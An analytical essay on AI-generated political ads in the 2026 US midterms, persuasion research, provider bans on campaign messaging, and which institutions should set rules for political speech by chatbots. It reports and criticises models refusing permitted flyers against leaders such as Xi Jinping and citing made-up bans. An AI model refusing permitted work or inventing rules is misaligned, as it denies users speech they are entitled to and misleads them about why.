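Some providers' bans did not keep AI out of the US midterms in November 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. That multiple implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 in 2024, so the increase started from a very small base. The $187 million paid for showing the ads to people, so it measures how widely campaigns spread them rather than how much of the work AI did.

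By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 campaign ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Some only used AI in place of stock footage, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue the candidate never gave. An unlabelled AI sunset doesn't mislead voters about a candidate, so the 70% figure doesn't measure deception. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, link the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws.

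Other ads are harder to judge. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans used AI to show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. A picture of two politicians who never stood together can mislead viewers, but they may also understand it as a claim that the two agree.

According to Deck's figures, about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. If every provider had banned campaign images, the ban would have affected Republicans much more, even if it was neutrally worded. The companies would have to expect accusations of bias, although the unequal effect wouldn't prove them.

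The totals don't show whose models made the ads. Viewers usually can't tell from a finished video, and a studio may use several tools for one ad. Campaigns may have broken OpenAI's or Midjourney's rules, or gone to companies that have no such rules. The bans may also have reduced the number of ads, but nobody knows how much campaigns would have spent without the bans. The spending is also poor evidence of what campaign chatbots could do, because the ads were videos, while the large persuasion experiments tested text conversations.

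### Does a ban reduce harm or move it elsewhere?

A consultant whom OpenAI turns away can use Anthropic's or Google's models, since neither company forbids honest mass messaging. The choice of model makes only a modest difference. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four models, raised support by 22 points. Grok 4, the weakest, raised it by 19, which was still more than the video did.

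The models in that first experiment carried out the persuasion task in every conversation. The researchers ran the experiment in August 2025, when Anthropic's policy still banned promoting any political position. Claude would presumably have done the same for a campaigner who gave it the same instructions. Anthropic would then have had to catch the campaigner by monitoring the account.

Someone who wants to avoid monitoring can use an open-weight model. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small version of Llama and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 replies. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so this setup still depended on OpenAI. But a skilled group could try to train a replacement from an open model, and many small models can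 run on a laptop.

Some campaigns will give up after a refusal instead of switching tools, but nobody appears to have measured how many. Those that give up are probably the least committed and least skilled, so foreign propaganda units are unlikely to be among them. If a refusal drives such a unit to an open-weight model, the provider also loses the ability to monitor it.

A rule is harder to escape when most providers share it. Nearly all the big companies forbid deception in some form, so someone who wants to deceive voters has fewer providers to choose from than an honest campaign with ten thousand text messages to write. If every provider copied OpenAI's ban on large-scale campaigning, honest campaigns would also have fewer providers to choose from. The ban would prevent more of the harm that OpenAI fears, but it would also restrict more speech.

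### Three rules under the human rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, can help weigh a restriction's benefits against its harms. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and share information and ideas of all kinds. A state may restrict that freedom only through a clear law, for one of the aims the treaty allows, such as protecting other people's rights or public order. The restriction must also be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it.

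The treaty binds states, so companies have no legal duty to pass this test. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) still applied it to six chatbots' policies, because the standard is global and experts had already used it to assess other digital companies. The paper acknowledges that AI companies also have free speech rights and business interests. Under the UN's nonbinding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid infringing people's rights.

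For a company, a published rule takes the place of a law. The company must also name an aim that the treaty would accept, and avoiding bad publicity isn't one. How easily users can go elsewhere also matters. OpenAI's ban applies only to its own products, whereas a state's ban applies to every printer in the country. This makes OpenAI's ban less of a burden but also less effective, which makes it harder to justify as necessary.

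OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging is unclear, because nobody can tell how many leaflets it allows. Its purpose, giving society time to adapt, isn't an aim the treaty recognizes, though OpenAI could restate it as protecting voters' right to a free election. The bigger problem is necessity, since OpenAI would have to explain, as with the DSA, why a label, a numerical limit and a rule against deception wouldn't be enough.

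Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. But labels are meant to tell voters when a message comes from AI, and voters who know this and still find an honest argument convincing haven't been wronged.

Voters may care more about a chatbot's political slant than about whether it is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics. It persuaded them less when they thought it was biased. Requiring a campaign chatbot to name its sponsor might therefore make voters more sceptical without silencing the campaign, although the experiment didn't test sponsorship notices.

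The aim of a ban on deception is much easier to defend, since a forged quotation or a false polling date interferes with voters' right to choose. Voters also can't reliably protect themselves. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between what share of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

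The ban is also fairly narrow, because it allows honest campaigning. Its weak point is the word "misleading", which people of different parties will interpret differently. A version that punishes honest mistakes goes too far, especially when the company's own model made them. A company could address both problems by forbidding only statements of fact that the user knows to be false, though the ban would then miss careless falsehoods.

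Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals to write flyers against Xi Jinping fail at the first step, because no published rule supports them. If they were meant to protect protesters, they would also fail on necessity, because a warning would restrict users less. Protecting Xi's reputation wouldn't justify the refusals either, since a flyer can criticise a leader without lying.

### Who bears the cost?

Restrictions burden some speakers much more than others. A national party that can't use ChatGPT for its emails has copywriters, consultants and the money to run its own model. A first-time challenger to a mayor may have a laptop and two free evenings a week. The mayor has a press office and a familiar name, so a ban that applies equally to both candidates can still help the mayor. OpenAI reduces this problem by allowing help with speeches, research and paperwork, which may be what a small campaign needs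 most.

Removing restrictions wouldn't necessarily help small campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete, but could also strengthen large companies, campaigns and states with access to the best models. AI may make an ad cheap to produce, but the $187 million spent in the midterms went toward getting people to see the ads. Influence could also shift to the companies that build the models, because they decide which positions the models can be used to argue for, and they already use some of that influence when they ban campaigning.

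Dissidents lose the most when models refuse to criticise leaders. An exile writing in a second language may have nobody else to ask for help, and asking a friend at home could endanger the friend. People who write in less widely spoken languages may also have little choice of model. If only one or two models write good Khmer, the argument that users can switch after a refusal no longer helps.

Supporters of OpenAI's ban can answer that a limit on scale spares the company from judging whether political claims are true. If OpenAI banned only deception, its staff or software would have to make those judgments, and they might make more mistakes about one side than the other. A limit on scale applies to every party, whether its messages are true or false.

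Supporters can also point out that a company can quickly lift a ban, but nobody can rerun an election if a later study finds that chatbots swayed it. Researchers struggle to keep up with new models. Chen and colleagues had to run their second experiment about three months after the first because new models had come out. Even Velez and colleagues, who found little effect from secret persuasion, warn that an effect of that size could matter in a close election.

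These are good reasons for a temporary limit on automated conversations with voters, where the evidence of persuasion is strongest. They would be more convincing if OpenAI said how many messages are too many and what it needs to learn before it lifts the ban. They don't justify stopping a volunteer from using ChatGPT to write twenty versions of a leaflet for different neighbourhoods if she has read each one and believes it is true.

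## Who should set the rules?

A temporary limit on automated conversations with voters may be justified, but it doesn't follow that OpenAI should decide when the limit ends. A parliament could decide instead, or a regulator, an independent board, a sample of the public, or users themselves. One way to compare these options is to ask who can remove the people who make the rule, whether those people are safe from the government of the day, whether the rule works across borders, and who corrects mistakes.

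Whether governments should set the rules matters more for political speech than for spam, because every government has a stake in what models write about it.

### Companies alone

Letting AI companies set their own rules, as they do now, has practical advantages. A company can change a rule within days for users in every country, and its staff are the first to see how people use the model. OpenAI calls its Model Spec an evolving document and revises parts of it based on use and public feedback. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sees a role for self-governance. He wants both self-governance and legislation, and considers self-governance quicker but less forceful.

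Few people take part in writing these rules, however. In the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), the law lecturer Kevin Frazier says that the drafters of the Model Spec and Claude's constitution will admit that a rather insular group wrote these documents ad hoc.

Users can't vote these drafters out, and it isn't clear who else could remove them. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body meant to hold the company to its mission, which has appointed a majority of the current board. Yoshino and Lemos call this innovative but criticise its secrecy. The trust's governing agreement isn't public, its trustees serve for only one year, and shareholders can override it through powers that few outsiders understand. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but the staff revolted, he returned within days, and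 most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

Neither arrangement was meant for a volunteer who has lost an account over fifty leaflets. The trust's comments appear at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress on goals such as strengthening democracy. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". An annual report may help investors and journalists judge the company, but a user with a complaint needs someone who can overrule the department that closed the account.

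### Competition

If companies' rules differ, users can pick the provider whose rules suit them. OpenAI forbids campaigns from building public chatbots on its models, but a campaign can build one on Claude. An exile whose flyer Claude refused to produce could have gotten it from Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI has released the Model Spec into the public domain, so a rival can adopt it and delete whatever it dislikes. Open-weight models give users the most freedom, because no company or official can withdraw a copy somebody has already downloaded.

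Competition works best for honest speech and badly for deception, because the campaign is the customer but the voter is the one harmed. A voter who receives a call with a false polling date never chose the model behind it and can't punish the provider by switching. A dishonest campaign will look for the provider with the most permissive rules, and each strict company can tell itself that its own rules only send business elsewhere.

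Customers also need to know what they are choosing between. *LLM Civic Discourse* suggests that long-term studies of models' political answers could guide businesses and consumers, but it also cites an index that found meaningful declines in how much providers disclose. To compare chatbots themselves, customers would have to ask each one for flyers against several presidents and repeat each request several times.

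### Legislatures

Voters can remove legislators, and a law can bind every campaign whichever model it uses, while a provider's usage policy covers only that provider's models. Under the EU's regulation on political advertising, for example, a campaign that switches from ChatGPT to a downloaded copy of Llama still has to label its ads.

Legislation is slow. Amodei has compared explaining AI to lawmakers with talking to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Yoshino and Lemos think legislatures will always lag behind, because companies will have moved on to new technology by the time lawmakers have dealt with the old.

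A more serious problem with legislation than its slowness is that a governing majority would be writing rules about criticism of itself. Thai law bans insulting the king, and a legislature could require models to follow that ban. This risk exists in democracies too. *LLM Civic Discourse* reports that leading civil society figures have raised the possibility of laws that stop models from discussing controversial subjects such as abortion. In the US, the First Amendment would be a strong defence against such a law, but a cautious company might change its model before any court had ruled.

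Legislatures are poorly suited to deciding which political arguments a model may write, but better suited to setting narrow rules that restrict every party equally, such as a ban on knowingly spreading false voting dates.

### A regulator that supervises company rules

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies write their own rules and public authorities check how the companies apply them. Brazil's electoral court tried a lighter version in 2026, when it required large platforms to submit plans for protecting the election. This arrangement uses the companies' technical knowledge without leaving them to evaluate themselves.

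The safety of government regulation depends on what the regulator checks. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to factual questions. To apply the policy, officials would have to decide which answers are distorted, and many factual questions in politics are disputed, such as whether a tax cut caused a recession or whether a protest was violent.

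In *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), Calvert points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and contrasts them with the Oversight Board's measurements of how models treat repressive governments. The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) objects that generative models' outputs are constitutionally protected expression. The FTC also illustrates why a regulator's independence matters. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and his officials accused Anthropic of building "woke AI" before the FTC made its proposal. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt describe Amodei publicly defending the company against that charge.

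A regulator would be much less dangerous if it checked only whether a company had published its rule, applied it to all parties and given a suspended user reasons, because it would not need an opinion on political issues such as a tax cut.

Another possibility is a private regulator with public backing. FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, and firms that deal with the public generally have to join. According to a Lawfare podcast, the White House may be about to set up something similar for AI. Compulsory membership would prevent companies from opting out, as they have with voluntary bodies. But the debate has mostly been about evaluating dangerous capabilities. A president who disliked the answers a company's chatbot gave could also use the regulator to keep that company out of the market.

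### An independent board

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt to have a non-state third party review a company's decisions about its users. Meta launched it in 2019 after a series of scandals, including the company's role in the spread of hatred against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. Its 20 members, who come from around the world, first ask whether Meta followed its own rules in a case, and then whether those rules comply with international human rights law.

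Meta must obey when the Board orders it to restore or remove a post. Yoshino, a Board member, recalls the decision to remove a speech in which the Board believed Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, was inciting violence against opponents. The members feared that he would shut down the internet or expel Facebook, but Meta complied. The Board can also recommend rule changes, which Meta must respond to but may reject.

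By mid-2026, the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. It counts about 75% of the recommendations as fully or partly adopted. Meta tracks 326 recommendations and praises the Board as an "industry-leading model" (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Both organisations have reasons to present the experiment as a success, and Meta may have ignored the difficult parts of the recommendations counted as partly adopted.

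Yoshino took the job only after repeated assurances that the decisions were binding, but now thinks the recommendations have done more. Many decisions corrected obvious mistakes that Meta would probably have fixed once someone looked at them, while a recommendation can change how the company treats millions of posts. His example is the labels for manipulated media that Meta adopted after a case about an altered video of Joe Biden.

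An AI company could easily send such a board its disputes over closed accounts. Refusals would be harder, because restoring a post resolves the dispute over it, but a model ordered to write one flyer might refuse the next. The board would have to rule on a pattern of refusals instead. It could require, for example, that a model that writes flyers against Trump be equally willing to write them against Xi Jinping. The company would then have to retrain the model and show that the retraining had worked.

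### What the Board asks of AI companies

The Oversight Board ended its 2026 study with recommendations to AI companies, over which it has no authority. It said companies should disclose government requests that affect their models' output, at every stage from training to use, and explain how they responded. They should publish a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law. They should tell users when a law, a company rule or government pressure leads to a refusal or shapes an answer, and name the country and the restriction. They should also look for speech restrictions that models have picked up unintentionally, report what they find and correct it. The Board also asked companies to explain their approach to the businesses and governments that build on their models.

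Disclosing government requests is the easiest of these because a company knows what officials have asked of it, though some governments may forbid disclosure. Since 2024, on the Board's advice, Meta has notified users when it removes a post because of a government request.

Telling users why a model refused is much harder. A company can record which rule a classifier was applying when it blocked a prompt, but when the model itself declines, nobody may know the reason, and the model's own explanation is unreliable. The company could still compare the refusal with its written policy and tell the user, "Our rules allow this request, but the model declined it." That would be more honest than citing a made-up ban on criticising world leaders, and the user would know it was worth trying again.

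Testing for inherited censorship does not require a new institution. The Board found the pattern using seven types of request and ordinary commercial access. A provider could run the same test in more languages before releasing each model, and could investigate the causes using training data that the Board did not have access to.

None of the companies appears to have responded publicly. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the Associated Press asked several of them for comment on the study and received no immediate reply. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board. On 1 October, the Board addressed AI developers again in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But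 We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

### Why other companies stayed away

Yoshino has asked other technology companies to join the Board, and says that one after another refused. They thought Meta controlled the Board, worried about confidentiality and didn't want a competitor to get the credit. They also had no need to pay, since anyone can learn from the Board's published opinions for free. Companies that had considered boards of their own gave Klonick a simpler explanation, that their reputations weren't suffering as badly as Meta's. Yoshino fears that AI companies, too, will act only after a crisis.

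The Board's other weakness is that it depends on Meta for money. Meta has given it more than $280 million, according to Quartz. The money goes into an irrevocable trust, so Meta can't take it back over a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to add more. In 2026, Meta committed enough to keep the Board running through 2028, as the Board's co-chair announced in Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta had told members the funding might end after 2028, had already cut the budget and was referring fewer cases. One option under discussion was a new body that would do similar work for other platforms.

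Yoshino says that if the Board were starting today, several companies should fund it. He and Lemos also want any AI board to have fixed, staggered terms, members who can be removed only for cause, and published reasons for its decisions. They are promoting their own institution as a model, so their criticism of its funding goes against their interest and is more credible.

### Multi-stakeholder standards

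The Global Network Initiative (GNI) brings companies together with human rights groups, academics and investors. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo helped found it in 2008, after an outcry over what American internet companies had done for China's censors and police. Members promise to ask governments to put their demands in writing, to interpret those demands narrowly and to challenge unlawful ones. Independent assessors periodically check whether members keep these promises. The Oversight Board cites the GNI's guidelines as an example that AI companies should learn from.

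AI companies could borrow a practice from social networks, which sometimes block a post only in the country whose law forbids it. Under a Thai court order, a company could use a classifier to block requests for flyers against the king only for users in Thailand. This wouldn't help those users, but a demonstrator in Brisbane could still get a flyer written. Refusals trained into the model are harder to limit to one country, because the same model usually serves both places.

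The GNI's standards cover government demands, so they leave out most of the rules at issue here. No government told OpenAI to ban scaled campaign messaging, and if a model picked up a reluctance from its training data, there is no demand to challenge. Outsiders also learn little about individual cases because the assessors' detailed findings are confidential. The digital rights group EFF left the GNI in 2013 because secret surveillance orders prevented member companies from speaking openly, even within the GNI.

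### Asking the public

OpenAI wrote in *Collective alignment* (2025) that "no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave." Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried asking the public.

In 2023, Anthropic ran its main experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to take part in decisions about technology. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. The team picked proposals that had support across groups with different opinions, turned them into a constitution and trained a model on it. They compared this model with one trained on principles Anthropic had written.

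The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than the other model and did equally well at language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused. The two models had similar political leanings, so public input changed how a model handled contentious requests without pushing it towards a party.

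The experiment had only a small effect on Anthropic's products. The model was a research project, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees promise in the method but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. Choosing statements with support across groups reduces that danger, but it also excludes proposals that divide people, as many proposals about political speech do. A panel will readily agree that a chatbot should be balanced, but if half its members want the chatbot to write attack ads and half don't, the constitution will probably contain nothing on the subject and the company will still decide.

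In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It then formed a team to continue the work, and in 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave. Their views largely matched the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. The survey was about the models' behaviour, so it wasn't a vote on the ban on scaled campaign messaging. OpenAI also chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Facebook once gave its users a nominally binding vote, but later abolished it.

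### Who gets to review Claude?

For its 2026 review of how its models handle free expression, Anthropic chose The Future of Free Speech, the Foundation for American Innovation and, again, the Collective Intelligence Project. When it announced the review in April, Anthropic gave no date for the results and didn't promise to publish them.

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, soon criticized the choice of partners. In *AI Claims Political Neutrality—but ‘Election Safeguards’ Partners Are Flush With Left-Leaning Cash*, Lucas (2026) pointed to left-leaning donors and to Democrats on the Collective Intelligence Project's advisory council, such as the deputy finance chair of the party's national committee. Anthropic replied that its partners' affiliations and funding span the political spectrum. The Foundation for American Innovation said no funder provides more than a tenth of its revenue,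 and the Collective Intelligence Project didn't respond.

The donations are weak evidence that the review was left-wing. Lucas himself reports that the Foundation for American Innovation gets more than $300,000 a year from each of two conservative foundations, and that The Future of Free Speech has taken money from libertarian and free-market groups. A 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech also found that chatbots were more likely to refuse prompts that called for right-of-centre answers, a finding that a left-wing partisan would be unlikely to publicise.

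A more troubling detail in the article is that two of the Collective Intelligence Project's donors, the Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation, bought shares in Anthropic in 2024. A reviewer whose donors profit when the company does well should disclose that prominently, though the purchases don't show that anyone influenced the review. Anthropic also picked all three partners itself. A board with its own budget, or a regulator choosing from a list of qualified reviewers, would have avoided part of this dispute, though surely not all.

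### Choice by the user

Many disagreements would disappear if users could set the rules for their own conversations. One person could ask for blunt partisan drafts, and another could ask for a warning whenever a draft leaves out the other side's best argument. The defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec already allow some of this, and according to the Oversight Board, xAI says it aims to "maximize" user control.

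However, a user's settings can't override the usage policy or reliably remove a reluctance that came from training. They also can't protect anyone else. If a user sets a model to "loyal supporter of the mayor" and ten thousand people receive the resulting messages, only the user has consented to the flattery.

### How the candidates compare

| Rule-maker | Who can remove it? | Is it safe from the government of the day? | Does it work across borders? | Who corrects errors? |
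|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies alone | Directors and shareholders | Partly; governments can threaten contracts and market access | Yes | The same company |
| Competition | Customers, by leaving | Mostly, if one good model stays available | Yes | Users, by switching; nobody for the people who receive messages |
| Legislature | Voters | No, except through the courts | Rarely | Courts and later legislatures |
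| Regulator | Usually a government or parliament | Only if the law secures its independence | Within its market | Courts |
| Independent board | Nobody directly, but the funder can stop paying | Mostly | Yes | The board, for the few cases it takes |
| GNI-style standards | Companies, by leaving | Partly; secret orders get in the way | Yes | Assessors, after the fact |
| Public input | The company, by not asking again | Mostly | Only with an international sample | The next consultation |
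| Choice by the user | The user | Mostly | Yes | The user, if the mistake is visible |

Rule-makers that voters can remove, directly or through their representatives, are also the most exposed to pressure from the government of the day, while those that can resist a government are accountable to almost no one. This is a reason to divide the work among several bodies. An essay in Just Security argues for several layers of oversight, including independent boards, watchdog groups, academic labs and councils of users. Yoshino likewise sees no conflict between private oversight and regulation. Critics worry that a board could help a company fend off laws, but he has found no evidence that the Oversight Board delayed the DSA.

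When several bodies share authority over a rule, each can blame the others. If a board, a regulator and a user council all have a say when an AI refuses to make an exile's political flyer, the exile may spend a year finding out which of them to ask. It would be clearer to give each kind of rule one main author.

### Different rules for different makers

Facts about voting, such as when polling stations close, are the simplest case. The election authority sets them, and providers need only report them correctly. When people ask Claude.ai how to register or where to vote in the US, Anthropic shows a banner that points them to TurboVote, a service of the nonpartisan group Democracy Works. Anthropic also tested how often its models searched the web when asked about the midterms, and two models did so 92% and 95% of the time. Legislatures can safely forbid people to falsify such facts, since the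 ban favours no party. In countries where the election authority itself misleads voters, a provider would also need an independent source.

There is no authority on political opinion, and a state that appointed one would endanger its critics. Users and competing providers should have the most say over the rules for political speech, and outside researchers should test whether a model treats parties and governments alike. A company would still have to choose a default for people who change no settings. Neutrality is a sensible default, provided the model still writes a partisan speech for a user who wants one.

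Opinion and information aren't always easy to separate. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that in a week before the midterms, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and hardly anyone asked whom to vote for. On Election Day, the share was more than 5%. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that most people still wanted information, but were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in contests such as judicial races and ballot measures. Many voters know nothing about the candidates for a county court, so a slight slant in the model could matter more there than in a Senate race. Researchers who test models for political bias should include these obscure contests.

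Legislatures should set the limits on mass campaigning in the long run, because these limits affect how parties compete and a law could set the same numerical limit for every campaign, whichever AI model it uses. Until then, companies will keep setting such limits, and a regulator could at least require them to publish the numbers.

Penalties need an outside check most of all, because violations are so rare. Anthropic found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002% of conversations, or about five in 250,000. A classifier that caught all five but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other conversations would flag about 250 that broke no rules. A person should therefore review a case before the company closes an account for political reasons, and someone outside the company should hear any appeal. In Europe, certified dispute bodies already hear appeals against social networks'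 decisions, and lawmakers could extend their role to chatbot accounts.

No national legislature is a good choice to write the rules for flyers against a foreign ruler, least of all that ruler's own. Companies could adopt a common standard, through a body like the Global Network Initiative (GNI), under which a government's restrictions never apply to users outside its territory. The Oversight Board or a university could then repeat the flyer test on each new model and publish the results, naming each model.
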